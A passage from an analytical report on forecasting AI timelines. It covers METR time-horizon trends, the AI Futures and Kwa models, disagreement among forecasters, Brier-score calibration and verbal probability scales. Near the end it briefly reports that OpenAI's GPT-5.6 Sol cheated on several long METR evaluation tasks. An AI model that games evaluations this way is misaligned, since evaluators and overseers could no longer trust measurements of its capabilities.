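The AI Futures model first extends METR's trend to the time horizon that its users think Automated Coder requires. It then adjusts the date for three factors that METR's simple trend line omits. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. Each doubling of the horizon may also become easier or harder than the last, even without the other two factors.

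The doubling difficulty growth factor controls this last influence. It plays the same role as r in the table above, but for effective compute instead of months. A value of 1 means that every doubling takes the same multiplication of effective compute, and a lower value means that each later doubling takes a smaller one. According to METR's January 2026 note, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast date for Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050, and forecasters have little data for setting it.

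Kokotajlo gave a smaller example in December 2025. Replacing superexponential growth with exponential growth, with nothing else changed, moved the forecast date for Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Combining exponential growth with the recent four-month doubling time moved the date back to 2030. A forecaster who combines the recent fast rate with strong superexponential growth may therefore count the same acceleration twice.

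After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A company with unlimited automated programmers would still have limited computing power for experiments, so better choices would matter more than faster coding. In the model's final stage, AI does all the research, and progress speeds up or slows down depending on whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

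The model's users run it many times with different parameter values. The project has data for only some of those values and chose the rest by intuition. Such simulations cover parameter uncertainty well, but every run shares the same equations. The size of that omission became visible when the AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model. With the forecaster Eli Lifland's central values, the date for a superhuman coder, the project's earlier milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

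| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly of how the horizon grows | 1 year | Parameter |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years | Structural |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to research | 1 year | Structural |

Three of the five years came from changes to the model. The old version did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. The project says these changes shifted its views more than new evidence did. Lifland allowed for further mistakes by moving the median for Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Those adjustments are guesses, but leaving them out would mean assuming that the new model has no serious errors.

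### A model without time horizons

Kwa responded to the AI Futures model's sensitivity by building a simpler one with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons and superexponential growth. Its main equation gives the speed at which software improves:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is how efficiently software uses computing power, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Researchers concentrate on the tasks that remain, so automating 99% of tasks has the same effect as having 100 times as many researchers. But α, the exponent on labour, is small because extra labour has diminishing returns. If α is 0.25, the hundredfold increase makes software improve only about 3.2 times as fast.

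β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, each tenfold gain in software efficiency divides the percentage growth rate by about 4.5 unless more researchers or computing power compensate. Whether growth speeds up depends on how the gains from automation compare with this slowdown.

The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Higher values of β and slower automation delay this date most, but even a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

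That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and says that testing the model on past data probably isn't feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The model also borrows much of its structure and its long-run forecast of computing power from the AI Futures model, so agreement between the two only weakly confirms either one.

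### Computing power, algorithms and AI's own help

Extending a trend to a future date assumes that its inputs will keep growing as they have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. It warns that extending such trends cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

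*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in computing power. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, it finds that a one-month horizon at 80% success could arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. If the four-month doubling time from February 2026 lengthens to eight months in February 2028, the date for the working-month horizon doesn't change, because that horizon has already been reached. The working-year horizon slips by about five months, and the 125-year horizon by almost three years. A developer can therefore mostly ignore a chip shortage expected in 2029 when planning for the next 18 months, but not when forecasting the 2030s.

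The blog post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the speed-up of 2024 and 2025 is evidence against a strict link between horizons and computing power, because horizons began growing much faster while total computing power did not. The post attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly because it started as a small share of their training. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post therefore predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, and Kokotajlo expected a slowdown for the same reason. The 3.6-month figure from November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown, though an estimate fitted to several years of models would be slow to reveal one.

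Progress in algorithms is harder to observe than computing power. According to Kwa, the two main uncertainties in forecasts of automated research are the difficulty of measuring this progress and how much real work AI can take over for a given increase in effective compute.

AI's contribution to AI research affects forecasts mainly through algorithms. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) discusses evidence that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so doubling the pace of discovery takes about four times the labour (2²). AI's help also has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

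Forecasters disagree about what would happen once AI can do all the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software would at first progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, and gives about a 60% chance that the pace would then keep rising. In the AI Futures model, better research taste alone makes successive doublings faster in 38% of simulations, while in the median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The two percentages are based on different definitions, but both leave it very uncertain whether growth would be faster than exponential.

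A trend fitted to the models of 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave in making them. A forecaster who multiplies that trend by the full measured speed-up from AI counts that help twice. The adjustment should cover only further increases in AI's contribution.

### Which observations would separate the curves

The competing curves give similar results at first. All four rows below start from 12 hours in February 2026, and the last three begin with a four-month doubling:

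| Growth | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 40 hours | 70 hours | 130 hours |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 80 hours | 180 hours | 370 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 95 hours | 270 hours | 770 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 125 hours | 610 hours | 5,000 hours |

Measurements in February 2027 could plausibly show whether the doubling time is seven months or four, but not whether doublings are getting shorter or longer. The forecasts for shortening and lengthening doublings, 80 and 125 hours, differ by a factor of only about 1.6, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 12. By February 2028 the two forecasts would differ by a factor of more than 13, enough to show up even in rough measurements.

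The working-week horizon of 40 hours reported in November 2026 is already some evidence for the faster growth rate. Starting from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours, the horizon would reach 40 hours in September 2026 if it doubled every four months, but only in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. But if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 20 hours, which is well inside the estimate's interval, the horizon would also reach 40 hours in September 2026 at the seven-month rate.

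Tests long enough to measure future models may not exist in time. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring time horizons by 2027, and that nobody would then be able to tell steady growth from a sudden rise. METR added the last model to its original chart in May 2026.

Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from experiments, repeated every six months, that measure how much AI speeds up programmers. These experiments don't need tasks that take a person a year. Kokotajlo also planned to watch AI companies' revenue, treating fourfold growth or more in 2026 as evidence for earlier dates and a doubling or less as evidence for later ones. Revenue is easy to measure but also depends on prices and competition, so it can distinguish only the extreme cases.

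Other observations could show what caused the acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused it, growth should slow as that training comes to use a large share of computing power, and scores on benchmarks unlike the training exercises should keep rising at their old pace. If AI's help with research is the main cause, scores on those benchmarks should start to rise faster too. Epoch AI's researchers check predictions six months ahead, so they could repeat the test on WeirdML V2 twice a year.

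*From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that under exponential or hyperbolic growth, uncertainty widens so fast that a median date may be of little use for decisions. It recommends running several models together and revising them often. While the models fit past data equally well, forecasters have to weight them by judgement and should publish the weights. A developer can't wait until February 2028 for the curves to separate, because with a four-month doubling time the trend reaches one working month in May 2027.

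## Disagreement among forecasters and their record so far

When several curves fit the same data, forecasters choose between them by judgement, and their choices differ. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a chance of around 20%, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI would speed up its own improvement enough, before 2029, to produce AI more competent than any human expert. Some disagreements like this disappear once both people define their terms, but others may last until the event happens or the deadline passes.

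### Definitions, evidence, models and judgement

Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different events. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that the economy will take decades to adapt to AI and has hardly started adapting, even in software engineering. A developer could accept this and still expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, because the first forecast is about how firms reorganise their work and the second is about what AI can do.

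Forecasters may also disagree because they have different evidence. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). Patel had spent three months debating the question and watching AI improve in fields where answers are easy to check, and had read METR's finding that Anthropic's research had sped up. Someone who had done none of this could reasonably have kept the earlier view.

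Different models can give very different dates from the same evidence. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts made through 2022, including two well-known models of when AI would transform the economy. One compared the computing power needed to train such an AI with the computation done by human brains or by evolution, then estimated when developers could afford it, with a median of 2052. The other treated past AI research as a long series of failed attempts, estimated how likely the next attempts were to succeed, and gave a 20% chance of such AI by 2100.

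The remaining differences come from judgement. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. They use the same definition and consider the same robots, yet Cotra thinks such systems are nearly imminent and Lee thinks they may never exist. Even within Epoch AI, two researchers once gave timelines for major milestones that differed by a factor of two or three.

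### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. It asked some of them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier.

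Nobody knows what caused the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Another possible cause is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions were about when the machines would be feasible.

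The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. The published date gives the two groups equal weight. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the published date had moved since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

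A reporting error can have a similar effect. In its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of them would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A panellist could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress", and so think it almost impossible that most of the panel would.

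### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance every day is well calibrated, but their forecasts do not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

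The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Honesty gives the best expected score. Someone who really believes 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain.

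The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides some real forecasts to score. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Treating each result as a yes-or-no question gives these scores:

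| Result | Experts' probability | Brier score | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
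| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Both groups did much worse than someone would have by answering 50% every time. The comparison is harsh on them, because a benchmark score could have taken many values and all four results are events that happened. Rapid progress in language models also drove all four results, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to four.

Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. They had not underestimated technology in general, since superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it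 cost $7.50. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so developers can't use it to decide whose distant forecasts to trust.

### Later forecasts and one that was too fast

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

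The experts' median forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate. METR's original chart ended with Mythos, so if the institute settles the question from that chart alone, the answer will be 3.1 hours and the experts will appear slightly too optimistic.

Todd (October 2026) compared many forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, which its AI had found. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters did worst, experts did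 somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd attributes some of the error to often choosing a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, but it did.

The best-known forecast of very fast progress erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75%. The scenario described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier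 than their median forecast, so the scenario's being early is weak evidence about their calibration.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Like Todd, Cotra chose a median between a slower and a faster trend.

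On 5 March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR's interval was wide, and gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 could solve most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time. Cotra found it hard to believe that, after ten more months of progress, the best models would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

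Cotra also began to doubt that very long time horizons mean much. Writing one command can't be divided into smaller tasks, but a month-long software project can usually be split into tasks of a few days or weeks. If every large project could be split this way, an AI that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

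It is still unclear how badly Cotra's January forecast missed. The 40-hour horizon reported in November, a working week, equals the 80th percentile of that forecast and is well short of the 100 hours Cotra expected in March. But the November figure comes from different tasks, and the year had several weeks left.

One result in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, so one such result is weak evidence of bias. Suppose half of forecasters are well calibrated and the other half underestimate progress so much that half of results land above their 80th percentile. One result above a forecaster's 80th percentile then raises the chance that the forecaster belongs to the second group from 50% to 71%. Three such results in a row, if independent, would raise it to 94%.

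A result above 100 hours would be much stronger evidence. Cotra's January percentiles fit a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which puts the chance of passing 100 hours at about 1%. If slow forecasters see a surprise that large 10% of the time, one such result would raise the chance that Cotra was slow from 50% to 91%. That result still couldn't show whether Cotra had misjudged the trend or given too narrow a range.

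Cotra's forecasts for 2025 also show how little can be learned from one year's results. Models scored lower than Cotra expected on nearly every benchmark, but AI companies' revenue grew almost sevenfold when Cotra had predicted it would triple. Lowering the 2026 time-horizon forecast to correct for the benchmark errors would have made it less accurate.

### The range of views in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters changed their views mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They took this to mean that AI was making overall progress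 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them rely on the same recent evidence of a speed-up, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had dated the AI Futures Project's earlier milestone, Automated Coder, in three ways: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue. The project took the similar results as a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness, but its forecasters changed their minds within three months.

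Other forecasters predict later dates, often for different milestones:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
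| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

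The forecasts from Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The forecaster at Redwood Research had nearly doubled an earlier figure of about 15% and described such guesses as unstable.

The experts' median of 2050 applies only if the milestone arrives before 2100. Their 75th percentile on the same condition was 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century moves the overall median to about 2057.

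Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil predicted that remote work would be fully automated in about 30 years, and said this meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely. If Erdil meant the same by "full automation" in November 2026, the predicted date had become about 15 years earlier in less than two years. A looser definition, such as automating most remote work, would give an earlier date even if Erdil's opinion about AI had not changed.

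Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps improving AI research without more chips or much new data. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years and considers the evidence too weak to justify a higher estimate. The same question prompted METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. METR noted that if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in less than a decade, and that some economic models predict automated research would then compress many years of progress into months. Erdil could accept the projection about agents and still doubt that progress would speed up that much.

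Debate has done little to narrow such gaps. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25%. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes how participants exchanged arguments and earned rewards for predicting the other side's answers. The superforecasters' median then fell to 2.5%, while the experts' stayed at 25%. Moving from 2.5% to 25% would take evidence 13 times as likely to appear if such growth is coming as if it isn't, and few arguments about the distant future are that strong.

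In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants spent weeks studying each other's views but did not converge. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most, which is more promising than repeating the arguments.

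### Should a developer average the forecasts?

The main argument for averaging forecasts is that individual errors partly cancel out. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Averaging also gives a developer's security and testing teams a single distribution, so they plan for the same dates.

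Errors cancel only as far as they are independent. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging the forecasts of ten independent forecasters reduces the standard deviation of the error by 68%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 20%, and adding more forecasters hardly helps. Todd and Cotra both chose numbers between the same two trends, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error.

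Averages also depend on how people calculate them. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance and another gives 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Epoch AI warned that combined dates from the models it reviewed were sensitive to the weights given to each model, and even more to the method of combining them. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts of the AI Impacts surveys also make judgement calls before averaging, when they fit a curve to each person's few answers.

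A developer could give more weight to the best forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a tournament for AI forecasting programs, a team of the top ten almost matched professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 did far worse. The tournament had many questions that were resolved quickly. Forecasts of full automation have no comparable record, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them.

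Forecasts of different milestones should not be averaged together. If one forecast gives 2027 for superhuman AI researchers and another gives 2040 for full automation, the midpoint is not a forecast of either event. Even when forecasts are for the same event, the average date can be one that no forecaster thinks likely, so it is safer to average the probabilities for each year.

A developer doesn't always need to average the forecasts. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and Erdil puts it at 20%, so a developer that would prepare a safeguard at a 10% chance should prepare it whichever forecaster is right. A more demanding step that made sense only above 30% would depend on how much weight the developer gave each estimate. Assuming Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" means 55%, the developer would take that step if it gave Kokotajlo's estimate more than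 about 29% of the weight.

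## Numbers, words and scenarios as ways to state uncertainty

A developer can compare Erdil's 20% with Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" because both are probabilities of the same event. Forecasts also reach developers as single dates, ranges, words such as "likely" or descriptions of possible futures, and each format leaves something out. Most rows below use the working-month example, in which the median date for a 167-hour time horizon was June 2027:

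| Format | Example | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | June 2027 | A date to plan around | How wrong the date could be |
| Interval | March to August 2027 (95%) | The effect of the errors the forecaster counted | The errors left out, and which dates in the range are most probable |
| Full distribution | A probability for every month | The chance of arrival by any date | Whether the curve comes from data or intuition |
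| Probability word | "Likely" by the end of June 2027 | Roughly which way the forecaster leans | The number the forecaster had in mind |
| Confidence rating | "Low confidence" | How good the evidence is | How probable the event is |
| Lower bound | A horizon of "at least 16 hours" | A level the model has probably reached | How much higher the true level is |
| Scenarios | Progress stalls, continues or accelerates | Different ways the future could go | How probable each one is |

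A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold but never that it hasn't. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would show that the model had crossed a developer's eight-hour threshold, but would be little help in determining whether it had crossed a 40-hour one.

Forecasters also use lower bounds, such as Cotra's March guess that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be over 100 hours. A result of 90 hours would count against that guess, but nobody could say by how much, because Cotra gave no probability for it. The percentiles Cotra gave in January for the same quantity imply that 90 hours would be very surprising.

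Scenarios suit deep uncertainty because forecasters can describe several futures without agreeing on their probabilities. But readers may mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects people to call the warnings in *AI 2027* discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully, because so many media outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a precise prediction.

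### Two meanings of "likely"

Some institutions give probability words fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, set out its current scale in a 2010 guidance note for its lead authors. US intelligence agencies use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, from 2015. The main terms are:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
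|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (US) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (US) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (IPCC), almost no chance (US) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC and intelligence scales both use "likely", but the two meanings share only the range from 66% to 80%. A 60% chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap one another, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas the intelligence scale puts each probability in one category.

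The low end of the scales matters more for safety decisions. Suppose a developer prepares a safeguard once the chance of a dangerous capability reaches 10%. If an IPCC author calls the capability "very unlikely", the chance is at most 10%. If an intelligence analyst uses the same phrase, the chance could be 20%, twice the developer's threshold.

A verbal probability scale discards information even when everyone agrees on what its terms mean. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a tournament on world events to a few categories, as a verbal scale does. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

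### Probability and confidence in the evidence

Both institutions also rate confidence separately from probability. IPCC authors choose one of five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good and consistent the evidence is and how far experts agree. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily merge the two and remember only "high".

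A single probability is enough if the developer has to decide today, because a good forecaster has already allowed for weak evidence when choosing it. If the developer can wait, the forecaster's confidence also matters, because it indicates how far the probability could move.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance that a capability will arrive next year, and the developer would take a costly step if the chance reached 30%. The first forecaster has strong evidence, and six more months of tests would leave the estimate between 15% and 25%. The second has very little evidence, and the tests would have a one-in-three chance of raising the estimate to 50% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 5%, which still averages 20%. The tests could change the developer's decision only if the developer relies on the second forecaster.

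METR (2026) gave a numerical estimate and a separate judgement of the evidence when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model had cheated on several of the most informative long tasks. Excluding those attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

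Anyone who saw only the 71-hour figure would have thought the model was far ahead of its rivals. The interval would have corrected that impression but ruled out almost nothing, so METR's judgement was the most useful part. A probability would have made it more useful, because a developer cannot tell from "we do not believe" whether METR saw a 2% or a 20% chance of being wrong. Readers also have to take some judgements on trust, such as those based on redacted evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

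### Experiments on readers

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

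People generally interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Their estimates also varied with their political and environmental views. Including numerical ranges in the sentences brought the estimates closer to the official meanings, whatever the reader's views. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages.

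*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) later tested four ways of presenting the probability words in the US intelligence scale, with 924 people online. When readers saw only the words, 32% of their interpretations matched the official range on average. When the range appeared in brackets after the word, 66% did. Readers who could click to open a table of the ranges, or see the range by hovering over the word, did little better than those who had no definitions.

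In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as forecasters may fear. Their five experiments had 5,780 participants in total and included a preregistered replication with a national sample and a trial on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a topic such as immigration or global warming, either alone or with its uncertainty stated as a numerical range or in words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

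Most of these participants were members of the public. A developer's forecasting staff know more about probability and AI, so they may be less inclined to interpret every probability word as closer to 50% than the writer intended. The trust experiments dealt with present facts, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts. None of the experiments measured whether readers made better decisions.

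Even experts can mean different probabilities by the same phrase. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent described how US intelligence analysts had agreed on a report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is an anecdote about one small group, but its members were professionals who had discussed the sentence at length before signing it. Adding a numerical range in brackets after the phrase would have taken little effort and exposed the disagreement immediately.

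### Words in the International AI Safety Report 2026

More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is meant to help governments with the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late to prevent harm.

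The executive summary states uncertainty mostly in words. It describes a slowdown, continuation or acceleration of progress by 2030 as "plausible", but gives no probability for any of the three. The possible causes it lists include a shortage of data or energy for a slowdown and AI's help with AI research for an acceleration. The chapter on capabilities adds four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. A developer can use these scenarios to check whether its plans would work in each case, but needs its own probabilities to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

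The report gives more information about evidence. Each section lists evidence gaps, and the introduction distinguishes risks with strong empirical support, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that researchers know mainly through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This partly serves the same purpose as the IPCC's confidence levels, but readers have to infer the level themselves.

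The summary's predictions would be hard to score. It says that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but doesn't give a date, a share of tasks or a numerical probability. So many people may have been able to agree only because the wording was vague. One contributor could take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 40%, and both could approve a sentence that used the word.

The word "reliably" can refer to different success rates. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was almost ten times as long when measured in December 2025. The two statements are compatible, because Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 80% of half-hour tasks if its success curve had a slope of 0.6. But *How do you measure an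 AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, used "reliably" when describing the trend in METR's 50% horizons.

### METR's chart without its error bars

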